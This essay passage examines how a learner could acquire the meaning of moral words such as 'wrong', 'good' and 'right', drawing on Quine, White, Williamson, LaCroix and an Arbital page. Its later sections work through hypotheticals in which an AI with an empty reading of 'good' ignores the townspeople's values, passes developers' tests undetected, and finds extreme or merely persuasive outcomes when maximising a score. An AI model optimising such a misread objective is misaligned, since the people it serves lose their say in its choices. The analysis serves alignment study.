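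Suppose that the word "wrong" picks out certain acts in each situation. One candidate meaning covers cruelty, theft and broken promises, and another covers every act. Both make "cruelty is wrong" true in all situations, but only the second makes "watering the plants is wrong" true. A learner that builds sentence meanings from word meanings can therefore tell the candidates apart without a finer notion of a proposition, provided that it hears "wrong" in sentences to which they give different truth values.

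Sets would even be enough to apply "wrong" correctly in every case. On the strong version of dependence, each wrong act has an underlying feature that would make any possible act wrong. Joining all these features with "or" produces an enormous description that covers exactly the wrong acts in every possible situation. A learner that took "wrong" to mean this description would always apply the word correctly, even though it would have missed what people have in mind.

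### Verdicts on particular acts

The candidate readings disagree mostly about occasion sentences, such as "that was wrong". Suppose a speaker judges 100 acts, 20 of them cruel, and calls 18 of the cruel acts and 8 of the others wrong. Each verdict then carries about 0.36 bits of information about whether the act was cruel. If every act were wrong, the speaker would have no reason to distinguish between them, so after 100 verdicts that reading scores about 36 bits lower than one that ties "wrong" to cruelty.

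Quine doubted that moral judgements are tied to observation in the way "it's raining" is. *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair, 2011) describes Quine's exchange on the subject with White, a colleague at Harvard. Quine grants for the sake of argument that everyone who saw a vicious beating would immediately accept "that's outrageous". He argues that the sentence would still differ from "it's raining", because people also apply it to acts that look harmless to anyone who lacks some background information. White replies that this is a matter of degree. Scientists say "that's green" on the basis of instrument readings that most people couldn't interpret, and nobody concludes that colour words are unconnected to observation. Sinclair partly agrees with White and thinks that some moral sentences are, for most practical purposes, independent of theory. *Quine on Ethics* (Alican, 2021) defends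 Quine on the grounds that we observe only an act, and then form an opinion about its morality or class it with other acts we have judged.

Their dispute is about whether observation can justify moral claims. For a learner that only has to understand what people mean, it is enough that verdicts vary with something it can find out. In Quine's example, people shown a man's face say yes or no to "bachelor" depending on what they know about him, so a learner could not work out the word from photographs alone, but could easily do so if it also had the marriage register. Likewise, whether people say "that was wrong" when someone rides off on a bicycle depends on whose bicycle it was and what the rider had promised, which a camera alone won't show.

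The learner can pool many speakers' verdicts, though with some care. According to Alican, Quine thought people differ less over morals than over food or art, because societies encourage conformity in morals and mostly leave tastes alone. But he also thought moral differences widen as one moves from households to whole cultures.

### Reasons, suppositions and quarrels

Quine adds that a sentence which gives few clues by itself is still connected to other sentences. The obvious connection is inference. From "cruelty is wrong" and "that was cruel", people conclude "that was wrong". But it matters how the learner collects this evidence. Suppose it asks whether people accept "if cruelty is wrong, then what he did was wrong", and treats "if" as logic textbooks do, so that the whole sentence is false only when the first part is true and the second false. Anyone who always accepts the first part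 will then accept the whole exactly when they accept the second. The same holds if the first part is "2+2=4", so this test doesn't distinguish "cruelty is wrong" from "2+2=4" for such people. Quine uses a general form of this argument against the philosophers Paul Grice and Peter Strawson, who had hoped to separate meanings by asking what would confirm each sentence under various assumptions.

Ordinary speakers find the first conditional reasonable and the second baffling. They accept "it was wrong because it was cruel" but would not accept "it was wrong because 2+2=4". They can also reason from suppositions they regard as impossible, as in "if cruelty weren't wrong, there would have been nothing wrong with what he did to the dog". On the standard theory of such conditionals, any conditional that starts from an impossibility is true, so a learner that relied on the theory would have to ignore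 this evidence. The theory also implies that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Adding impossible worlds to the theory lets the learner treat some of these conditionals as false.

Timothy Williamson warns against building theories of meaning on judgements like these. People readily say that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but resist saying that she is a female fox because she is a vixen, although "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms. He concludes that rough mental shortcuts produce the judgements. That may be a good reason not to draw conclusions from them about the nature of propositions, but a learner can still use any regularity in what people accept, as long as its speaker model allows for the shortcuts.

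Disagreement is another source of evidence, but a truth-maximising rule misuses it. Suppose 50 people say that eating meat is wrong and 50 say that it isn't. If the words mean the same for everyone and "not" means negation, at most 50 of the 100 statements are true. If "eating meat is wrong" means "I disapprove of eating meat", all 100 are true, assuming that everyone is sincere. The rule would therefore select a controversial theory of ethics merely because people disagree, and would favour it more strongly the more they disagree. Yet the two sides argue with each other, which counts against reading their statements as reports about themselves, as it did in the quarrel about rain at the window.

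The way people change their minds also shows which statements they treat as relevant to each other. White's example is a woman who accepts that taking a human life is wrong, has ended a pregnancy and feels that she did nothing wrong. She may give up the principle or deny that the fetus was a human being, much as a chemist surprised by the colour of litmus paper may revise any of several assumptions. If the principle had meant 2+2=4, her feeling would have given her no reason to revise it. Finally, people act on what they say. Someone who calls an act wrong may try to stop it, demand an apology or avoid the culprit, and a good reading of "wrong" should help to predict such behaviour.

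### An objective that ranks everything equally

Misreading a truism does harm only when someone relies on it, as the machine does when it uses the same word to decide what to do. Suppose a town asks an AI to choose between three uses of a plot of land and tells it to bring about whatever people would call good. The AI scores each option by the probability that the result is good, minus a small penalty for cost.

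| Option | Chance that the result is good | Cost | Score if "good" has its intended meaning | Score if everything counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a clinic | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lay out a park | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With the intended meaning of "good", the AI builds the clinic. If "good" is always satisfied, the first term is 1 for every option, and the AI does nothing because that costs least. Without the cost term, all three options would tie, and the choice might depend on their order in the list. If the software supplier had added a tiny bonus for projects that use its own products, the bonus would decide the choice. The townspeople's values have no influence whenever "good" is always satisfied.

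A meaning that is almost always satisfied does nearly as badly. Read "good" as "good, or there has been no earthquake here today", and let the chance of an earthquake be one in a thousand, whatever the AI does. The first term becomes

0.999 + 0.001 × (chance that the result is good).

The options stay in the correct order on this term, but the clinic's lead over doing nothing shrinks from 0.8 to 0.0008, and the difference in cost easily outweighs it. An AI that considered nothing else would still choose correctly, but real systems nearly always have other considerations, even if only the cost of acting.

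Prohibitions have the opposite problem. If "wrong" covers every act, an AI told to do nothing wrong must treat every option as forbidden, so it again has no ranking of them.

### Why tests might miss it

People also say that cruelty isn't good. If the learner keeps the meanings of "good" and "not" the same in every sentence, this rules out a reading on which everything is good, but not every empty reading. If "kindness" means the number 2, "cruelty" means 3, "good" means "even" and "wrong" means "odd", then "kindness is good", "cruelty is wrong", "cruelty is not good" and "kindness is not wrong" are all necessary truths, and the words combine in the normal way. Neither a clinic nor a park is an even number, so an AI with this reading would find that no outcome is good and would again give every option the same score, this time zero.

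A learner could make this mistake about value words and still understand everything else, because daily evidence fixes the meanings of "rain" and "clinic", but truisms don't fix the meaning of "good". Suppose the developers test it on 1,000 questions, of which 980 are about facts or are truisms such as "is cruelty wrong?". The other 20 ask for verdicts on particular acts, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". A learner with the intended reading that is right 95% of the time scores about 950. One that does equally well on the 980 but answers "yes" to all 20 verdict questions scores about 941. Chance alone would often produce a difference of nine between two runs of such a test. The developers would notice the problem only if they scored the verdicts separately and the right answer was sometimes "no".

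### Whether understanding "right" is enough

Many people would find this worry artificial. Ordinary training text uses "wrong" not only in truisms but also in many verdicts, excuses, quarrels and apologies, and these uses are evidence that the word isn't empty. On this view, a machine that is competent in English already understands "right" and "good", so people can simply ask it to do the right thing.

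LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, agrees that language is indispensable but denies that it is sufficient. LaCroix borrows a result from economics that if an employer knows everything an agent knows and does, the employer can in theory write a contract that makes the agent behave exactly as the employer would, even if their aims conflict. Two parties with the same aim can still fail. For example, if one picks a number and both get paid only when the other guesses it, they will usually lose. LaCroix therefore blames missing information more than conflicting aims.

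The machine that reads "good" as always satisfied is like the partner who has to guess the number. It may be willing to do what people want, but it has received only their words, not the information in them. A contract would not help, because a clause requiring good outcomes would be as empty to the machine as any other sentence with "good" in it. The case therefore supports LaCroix's emphasis on information and shows why exchanging sentences isn't enough to convey it.

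LaCroix also argues that language models learn the form of language without its meaning, so their progress is no reason for optimism. This argument has held up less well, because LaCroix allows that functional understanding may be enough, and present systems show a great deal of it when they correctly carry out long, unfamiliar instructions.

Arbital was a reference site on mathematics and AI alignment. Its page *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* examines whether a powerful system that understands ordinary language well would do what we intuitively regard as right if we told it to "do the right thing". The case against begins with the claim that human values are complicated and that nothing about intelligence as such favours them. The boundary of "right" therefore takes a lot of information to specify, although it seems simple to us. If 18 things matter to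 whether an outcome is right, but only 17 of them vary in the examples the system learns from, it can't discover the eighteenth.

A meaning of "right" that omits one of 18 conditions is weaker than the correct one, so the subset problem arises again. (The always-satisfied meaning omits all 18.) The size principle doesn't help if every outcome people judged, good or bad, happened to meet the missing condition. The omission might never matter in ordinary use. But a system searching for the highest-scoring outcome will consider extreme cases, where it may score higher on the other 17 conditions by violating the missing one. Defining "right" as whatever a person could be brought to call right doesn't work either, because the search would then find outcomes that are merely persuasive.

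In a long reply on the same page, a respondent calls these arguments weak. If values contain a lot of information, the system may simply need proportionately more data, which would make the task harder but not impossible. The respondent agrees that "right" doesn't mean "what a person would accept after a persuasive argument", but thinks a system competent in English would rule out that definition. The respondent also denies that "do the right thing" has to mean constructing a measure of rightness and maximising it, because people who try to do the right thing have incomplete and tentative views, though some are firm, such as those about overriding other people's choices.

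The reply is convincing about what the instruction means, since most people would think that somebody who pursued a single measure of rightness to extremes had misunderstood it. It is less convincing about data, because if nobody has thought of the eighteenth condition, no amount of text will include examples that vary it. The harm this does depends largely on how the system acts. A system that maximises a score is pushed towards cases where its understanding of "right" is least reliable, while one that treats its views as tentative can stop at an unfamiliar case and ask for a verdict.
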